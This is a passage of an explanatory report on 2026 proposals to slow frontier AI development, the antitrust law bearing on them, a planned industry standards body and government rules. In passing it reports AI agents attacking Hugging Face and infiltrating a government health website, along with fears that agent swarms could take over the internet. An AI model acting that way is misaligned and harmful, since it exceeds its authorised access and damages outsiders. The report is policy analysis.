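Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the problem the two firms faced in a single round of the first section's sharing example. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for the new capabilities.

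On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gives is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

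Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, so he believes that even one or two extra years would be useful. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
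2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In terms of the sharing example, the evaluators would raise p, the chance of catching a company that breaks its promise. A promise to slow down needs this kind of check because competitors cannot see one another's training runs.

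The antitrust problem arises at the second step. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report, quotes him as writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But limits on the rate of progress go well beyond conversations. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, notes that the essay also brings up limits on the computing power used for training, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI.

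Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call, and Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release.

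Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is persuasive for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but much less so for harm to outsiders, which Askell and colleagues gave as one reason to expect too little investment in safety. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by an OpenAI evaluation, and it was not a customer that could respond by taking its business elsewhere.

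### How American law treats an agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A court therefore has to decide whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

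A court can infer an unwritten agreement from meetings, messages and behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, because competitors often respond to the same events in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic did not violate section 1 if each paused training after the Hugging Face accident because it feared a similar one, but they probably made an agreement if each paused because the other had promised to do the same.

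Public statements can also lead to antitrust charges. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, accused the coupon publisher Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. Amodei's essay gives much weaker grounds for such a charge, because he asked for government support before any legally doubtful coordination. Companies would take a greater risk by announcing how many weeks they would wait if others waited too.

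Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effects. Holland & Knight list price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. A slowdown could count as restricting output if its only immediate effect were fewer or weaker models. The Justice Department can prosecute the most blatant agreements as crimes, and private parties who prove harm from any illegal agreement can claim three times their losses.

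Good intentions offer little protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition and a court could not override that choice. In 1990 it ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped accepting poor defendants as clients until the city raised their fees, even though higher fees might have given those defendants better lawyers.

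Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can then try to show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have obtained the benefit in a less restrictive way.

Even this more generous test fits catastrophic risk badly. In an invented example, a three-month delay costs customers $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of $5 billion (0.01 × $500 billion). Much of that benefit would go to people who never buy an AI model. The companies would have to convince a court that preventing the disaster benefits competition, not just the public.

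David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks they could. Clubic reports his view that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which competitors may accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For instance, two companies that develop a product together can agree not to sell a competing version while they work on it.

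Lawrence's argument depends on what the joint project is. If several developers build a test for a newly discovered danger and wait two weeks for the results, the delay serves the test. If they simply agree to build less capable models, the restriction serves no separate project. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told reporters that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have emphasised common safety protocols instead and treated later releases as a consequence. Different wording would not save an agreement whose real purpose was delay, but a project that included real safety work would be much easier to defend.

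### Sharing information, setting standards and doing joint research

Competitors can usually exchange information legally, but the exchange becomes a problem when it helps them coordinate, particularly in a market with few sellers. Sharing future prices, production plans or release dates is dangerous because each company can adjust its own plans in response. It can also be evidence of a secret agreement.

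Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk, as the Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. The statement covers attack signatures, threat indicators and defensive measures. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, considers it a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models, but warns that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate their release dates or the pace of development.

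The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added a statutory antitrust exemption that lets private companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, but not fix prices or divide markets. The exemption does not clearly cover a jailbreak for biological weapons, which may involve no attack on a computer system. It is also less secure than the policy behind it because it can expire. Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, let it lapse, and revived it that November only until the end of January 2026. A company that relies on the exemption needs to check that a later extension is in force when it shares information.

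In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their more general advice, the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, had contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One protected joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do comparable work. A project between OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified, but it would have been difficult to find three comparable groups outside a project that included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

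AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies began asking the public for ideas on replacement guidelines in February 2026, closed the comment period in May and had issued nothing by July. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal of the old guidelines had "left millions of businesses in the dark". But the old safety zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se, so new guidelines of the same kind would help with joint research more than with a slowdown.

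The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research somewhat firmer protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies, anyone who later sues them successfully can generally recover only actual losses, not three times as much. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

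Holland & Knight call this protection partial. The Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict what members may research outside the joint project, as a limit on each company's own training would. Developers could use the protection for a shared safety laboratory, but it would not help them much with a slowdown.

### The European rules

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, is at least as broad. It covers formal agreements and looser "concerted practices", explicitly including those that limit production, technical development or investment. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and does not eliminate competition. They normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. According to Clubic, the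 European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on emissions technology and agreeing not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. A safety standard could break the same rule if AI companies treated it as a maximum. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has nevertheless said she will invite developers to discuss how the EU can support their efforts to control the pace of frontier AI development, according to Fladgate.

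### Four agreements compared

No court has ruled on an AI safety agreement of this kind, so the ranking below, from safest to riskiest, is a judgement about existing law.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the United States | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Usually lawful | Adding release dates, prices or product plans |
| Adopting a common test | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Using the test to exclude competitors, or agreeing to withhold every model that fails |
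| Jointly delaying a release | Possibly illegal per se | Choosing a date without any specific safety work to finish |
| Capping training compute | Possibly illegal per se | Applying the cap to all research, with no end date |

Sharing a vulnerability is safest because it need not change what any company sells. The recipient decides for itself how to respond. The Forum's 2025 agreement covers this kind of sharing. Its members still have to be careful about details, since a warning that "our March release can do this too" would reveal a launch date that the others do not need. A staff member or lawyer at the Forum could remove the date before passing on the report.

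A common test is riskier because it can influence which products reach the market. AI Central points out that a company that helps choose a safety threshold can affect when a competitor's model meets it. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar abuse in 1988. Makers of steel electrical conduit had filled a fire safety association's annual meeting with supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Court held that the manufacturers were not immune from antitrust law merely because governments often adopted the code.

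Developers can reduce this danger by letting outsiders help write the test, publishing the criteria and letting each company decide how to respond to a poor result. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models, building on their 2025 exercise. Fladgate reports that the agreement would cover commercially available models and that neither side would keep the other's data. Each company could therefore look for weaknesses in the other's models without gaining control over their launch.

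A joint delay prevents customers from buying a product they could otherwise have had, even if only for a few months. The companies would have their best argument if they had all found the same serious flaw and agreed to wait until they had repaired it, because they could then claim that the repair required the delay. Holland & Knight describe a related possibility, in which a model that reaches a specified capability must pass certain safety checks before its developer continues. This ties the delay to evidence, but competitors would still be deciding together when each of them may proceed.

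A cap on training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, is probably the riskiest of the four. It would limit every new model, including ones that nobody had found dangerous. It could also preserve the leading companies' advantage, because a smaller competitor could no longer catch up by spending more. Chip makers and data centre operators would lose business, so they might sue, as might customers. Inspectors can check a cap more easily than a promise to be careful, so it may be one of the more effective ways to slow development. But a clear limit would also make it easy for a plaintiff to show that the companies had restricted output.

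### Who thinks a waiver is necessary?

Three days after the essay appeared, Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He objected that regulation would create barriers for newcomers while an exemption would let the established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly complained about rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Clubic reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

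Many opponents of a waiver do not object to safety cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so companies need no exemption for it. Mondaq also cites Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, who argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

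OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, took much the same position. He told reporters in Washington on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not think the companies needed a waiver for these talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of another Bloomberg report, adds that he compared the discussions to safety cooperation between airlines. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* links the talks to the companies' plans for a standards body.

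Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, which Asianet Newsable distinguishes from a broader agreement to slow or stop development, much as airlines can share accident reports without agreeing to fly fewer planes. Amodei's essay covers both, and its proposed limits on progress are much more likely to need an antitrust waiver. His phrase "safety conversations" made the request sound narrower than the plan it was meant to support.

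Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the antitrust division, warned that companies could face claims of manipulating quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures, according to Clubic. An exemption for every agreement about safety might also protect agreements of this kind, so Congress would need to define the permitted purpose carefully.

The Justice Department was more open to discussion than Ferguson. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was willing to consider "creative solutions" but would still act against unlawful collaboration. His successor in charge of the division, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to account for AI. He offered to meet any frontier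 developer with a concern and, according to Perfil, said that none had asked for a meeting.

That had apparently changed by 7 October. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The waiver in Amodei's essay was much narrower. Some members of Congress also resisted the idea because they feared it would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

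### Three routes to permission

The quickest route is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. A letter could reassure developers about a shared test or a system for reporting jailbreaks. It would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. A letter is a poor basis for a joint slowdown because a single customer or competitor could still sue for triple damages.

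A statute would give much stronger protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that the proposal had been added to Congress's annual defence bill by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable. The proposal would mainly protect exchanges that antitrust officials already consider lawful if companies design them properly. Nothing in the reported list would allow companies to limit compute or agree on release dates.

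The government could also supervise the agreement. The Defense Production Act lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence requires it, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would have to approve the agreement and monitor the meetings. An AI slowdown would be a new and disputed use of the Act, and would need the President's support. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

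Companies can avoid most of the antitrust problem if the government requires them to slow down. They can lobby together for such a rule, because the law generally protects joint appeals to government even when the companies would profit. Unlike a waiver, a compulsory rule would also cover developers that refuse to cooperate. In his September essay, Amodei calls regulation "the most effective method of pacing" for this reason. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage and objects that the burden of regulation would fall hardest on new companies. Exempting small developers from some duties could reduce that burden, though a small company that trained a dangerous model would still need supervision.

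Amodei (2026) put more weight on legislation in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. In September he had described his second step as coordination between companies, but he now described governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposed five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves, so that people stay involved, and would control the general pace of progress. An antitrust waiver is not among the five. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, says that under his plan the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

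Anthropic had meanwhile postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei that Hot Air reproduces. It did not need a waiver to do this alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that this kind of careful management is enough and objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race too.

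On 3 December the Justice Department published a nine-page memo on how companies should handle AI under existing law. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department calls for rigorous internal controls and warns that prosecutors will pursue misconduct, but says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The reported advice concerns what each company does with its own systems and does not give competitors permission to slow development together.

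## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to test the most powerful AI models before their developers release them. He wrote that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. The body could start work without a compulsory government rule and later help to apply one. Such a rule would spare AI companies much of the antitrust risk of coordinating with one another.

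### Hassabis's proposal

At first, developers would voluntarily give the authority each new model up to 30 days before release. Its testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deceptive behaviour. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but not start-ups or academic systems.

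Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would work under federal oversight, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. It would also encourage frontier developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis says it should be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

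Most of the money would come from the industry, because Hassabis thought the body needed a substantial budget to attract skilled testers and pay for computing. A rough calculation supports his view. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, the body would receive 36 models a year. At 30 days per review, about three models would be under review at any time (36 × 30 / 365), so the body would need several expert teams working all year.

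Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all welcomed the proposal within about a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction, but in June he had argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Barring untested models from the US market would put some pressure on companies that want to sell there, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model for anyone to download.

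### How FINRA works

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. With few exceptions, a brokerage firm that wants to deal with the American public must join FINRA, and its brokers must pass qualifying examinations. FINRA then regulates them in four steps:

1. It drafts rules and sends them to its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC normally invites public comment before it approves or rejects a rule.
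2. FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and can demand their records.
3. If they find a breach, FINRA can bring a disciplinary case, which may end in a fine, a suspension or a ban from the industry.
4. The firm or broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA oversees roughly 3,300 firms, employs about 4,000 people and spends well over $1 billion a year, more than 300 times the Frontier Model Forum's reported revenue. Each year it usually imposes tens of millions of dollars in fines and commonly bans more than 100 people. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine until then, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

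Even this system can fail badly. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA and its predecessor for decades, but neither they nor the SEC uncovered his investment fraud before he confessed in 2008.

FINRA's history also bears on the order of Hassabis's two stages. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind investment firms' original code, and the firms tried to continue with a voluntary one. Congress then passed the Maloney Act of 1938, which let the SEC register a self-regulatory association for brokers. Membership was voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 1983, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give non-members the discounts they gave one another, so firms already had a strong commercial reason to join.

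### From federal oversight to an industry plan

The White House initially seemed interested. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy took this as a sign that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a design.

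Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be true, since officials could have withdrawn their support because Zuckerberg and Huang objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

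On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. It said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. The name, the launch date, the possible leaders and the decision to proceed without government oversight all come from The Information's unnamed sources. Other outlets' reports repeat these details but do not independently confirm them, and Stan states that The Next Web had not verified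 them.

Those sources described four tasks for the new body:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but members doubted that it had the resources to test the most advanced models.

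### What exists in December 2026

By early December, the three companies had not publicly confirmed that SAFA had launched. A news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in early October, but without a statement from the companies this is not good evidence. The launch window extends into 2027, so their silence does not mean they have abandoned the plan.

SAFA also has no confirmed chief executive. The Information's sources named several people under discussion for the leading posts, including former Trump AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, former Biden science adviser Arati Prabhakar and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali summary of the same report, says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

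The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. OpenAI's competitors would presumably not regard Christiano as neutral unless he gave up his board seat or stayed out of decisions about OpenAI's models.

The three companies have not announced a membership list or any penalties. Unnamed sources expected SAFA to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first assessments, though its standards might later apply to them if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how SAFA could apply its standards to a company that refused to join.

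### SAFA and FINRA compared

The September plan resembles FINRA in its proposed tasks but lacks most of the features that give FINRA authority.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary tests, later compulsory for the US market | Undecided |
| Money | Industry fees | Mostly from industry | No funding plan announced |
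| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | A majority of independent experts | No board announced |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves them | The body develops tests under federal oversight | The body writes standards without government oversight |
| Checks | FINRA's examiners inspect firms | The body tests models with federal agencies | Outside testers and accredited auditors, perhaps SAFA's own tests |
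| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | No detailed procedure | None announced |

Without legal backing, SAFA could not easily keep a member that faced a heavy penalty. Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by releasing a model a month early, without the required test. A $300 million fine should deter this. But if leaving SAFA would cost the developer only $50 million in reputation and lost contracts, it can release the model, resign instead of paying the fine, and gain $150 million overall. Unless members have signed a contract that a court will enforce, the largest fine SAFA can collect is roughly what membership is worth to the offender. By contrast, a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public by law.

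SAFA could make membership more valuable. If banks and hospitals bought AI only from certified developers, or insurers charged uncertified ones more, leaving would become expensive even without a law. INPO gets some of its influence this way, through its members' insurer.

Each member would also have more financial influence over SAFA than a typical brokerage has over FINRA. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares, any of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit money and model access for several years in a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They want the access to include models used only internally.

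A supervising regulator also protects outsiders from the self-regulatory body. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that gives large firms an unjustified advantage, and a broker can ask the SEC to overturn a FINRA penalty. A small AI company that objected to SAFA's definition of a frontier model would have to complain to a body its competitors had founded, or sue.

SAFA would risk antitrust liability if it told members not to work with an uncertified developer. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable under antitrust law after it ordered its members to remove their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas broker who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. The Court noted that the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision.

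Certification would not protect a developer from government restrictions either. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 even though government testers had reportedly raised no objection. Under Hassabis's original plan, federal officials would have shared responsibility for the tests, so they might have found it harder to ignore a good result than they would with a purely private certificate.

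### The cartel charge and other objections

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post on 13 September he agreed that AI needed guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. SAFA's founders would help decide which models count as frontier, what tests those models must pass and who is qualified to audit them. Each decision could put a competitor at a disadvantage, especially an open-source developer, which cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

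Hassabis would exempt start-ups, which partly answers Gomez, though a growing company could still reach the threshold at a bad time. SAFA is also expected to leave Meta out at first, which is some evidence against the cartel charge. A cartel would usually want to bind such a large competitor, but this arrangement would let Meta release models without the cost or delay of SAFA's tests.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. A majority of public members on the board would help, but FINRA's critics worry that even public members can acquire ties to the industry over time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to separate the work, with donors unconnected to the industry paying for the standards, AI companies paying for shared testing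 tools, and research institutes and civil rights groups carrying out the evaluations.

This would make it harder for a company to influence its own grade. It would also be hard to fund, because people who write good standards are expensive to hire and AI companies are competing for them.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that any body with early access to every company's models would attract foreign spies. They recommend certifying developers' processes and monitoring continuously, since a test result may be out of date soon after a model changes. But Responsible Care's auditors certified processes too, with no discernible effect on emissions. A developer could have excellent processes and still release a dangerous model, so SAFA would need to test models as well.

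Other critics fear that self-regulation will replace law. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI insists that standards be mandatory and that the government have final authority over them. ARI points out that developers have weakened some of their own safety commitments over the past year. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern without solving the underlying problem.

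### Speed, expertise and stalled legislation

Supporters can reply that a private body would start sooner. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Congress rarely works that fast. But negotiations between three competitors can also be slow. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be operating before the end of 2026, and by early December its private successor had not yet announced a chief executive.

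The argument from expertise is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues, who include former senior officials of two federal agencies, acknowledge that private companies employ a growing share of the people able to test frontier models properly. This is a good reason to use company engineers and money, but it does not require giving the companies control. FINRA, for example, relies on industry knowledge, but the SEC decides which of FINRA's rules take effect.

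In September supporters could also point out that federal legislation had stalled. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three serious proposals by 4 December:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. It has sponsors from both parties.
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
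- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but, like the other two, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

None has become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which would leave time for a private body to do useful work.

Some states already have binding rules. Tam notes in *United States* that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. SAFA could help developers comply by defining what an incident report or an audit should contain. The greater danger is that the companies would then cite SAFA to Congress as a reason not to pass a federal law.

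### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, President Trump hosted AI executives for the signing of the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They included both companies whose chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the executive order, probably because the accord required much less of them than the order would have.

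The accord is voluntary and only 308 words long. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists four things each company should do: monitor its models during training and deployment, make an internal team responsible for this, hire an outsider to assess its practices, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. These steps go little further than what leading developers had already promised. The accord sets no common test or penalty, so each company is left to judge its own performance. Robinson called it "no substitute for hard law".

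The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety suggests this might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei had sought. That would be a generous reading of one sentence. Customers could also still sue, and one lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

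On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee aims to hold its first compliance review by then. SAFA had planned to accredit auditors but is very unlikely to do so in time, so the companies will choose their own before anyone has agreed on what qualifications an auditor of a frontier developer needs.

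### Australia's compulsory alternative

The Australian government plans to legislate mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. It announced the plan on 10 November 2026, when it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website.

*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to keep their systems secure throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt when the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

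Several of these duties overlap with SAFA's planned work, particularly outside evaluation and incident reporting. Unlike SAFA's requirements, they would still apply to a company that resigned, although it could avoid them by no longer operating in Australia. Because Australia is a small market, its regulator would have less power over an American developer than the US government would. Similar rules in several countries would be harder to avoid.

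According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee's final report recommends that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The committee suggested that companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so they might not need a separate team of Australian evaluators.

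To preserve the candour that voluntary bodies value, the committee also recommended that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using certain information it must report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. If Parliament adopts this rule, companies would have less reason to hide an incident, but reporting it would not excuse them from responsibility.

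The Australian plan is still a statement of policy. The government has not published a bill or a starting date, and has not decided how large the penalties would be or which companies the law would cover. It also has to define a reportable incident and set a deadline for reporting one.
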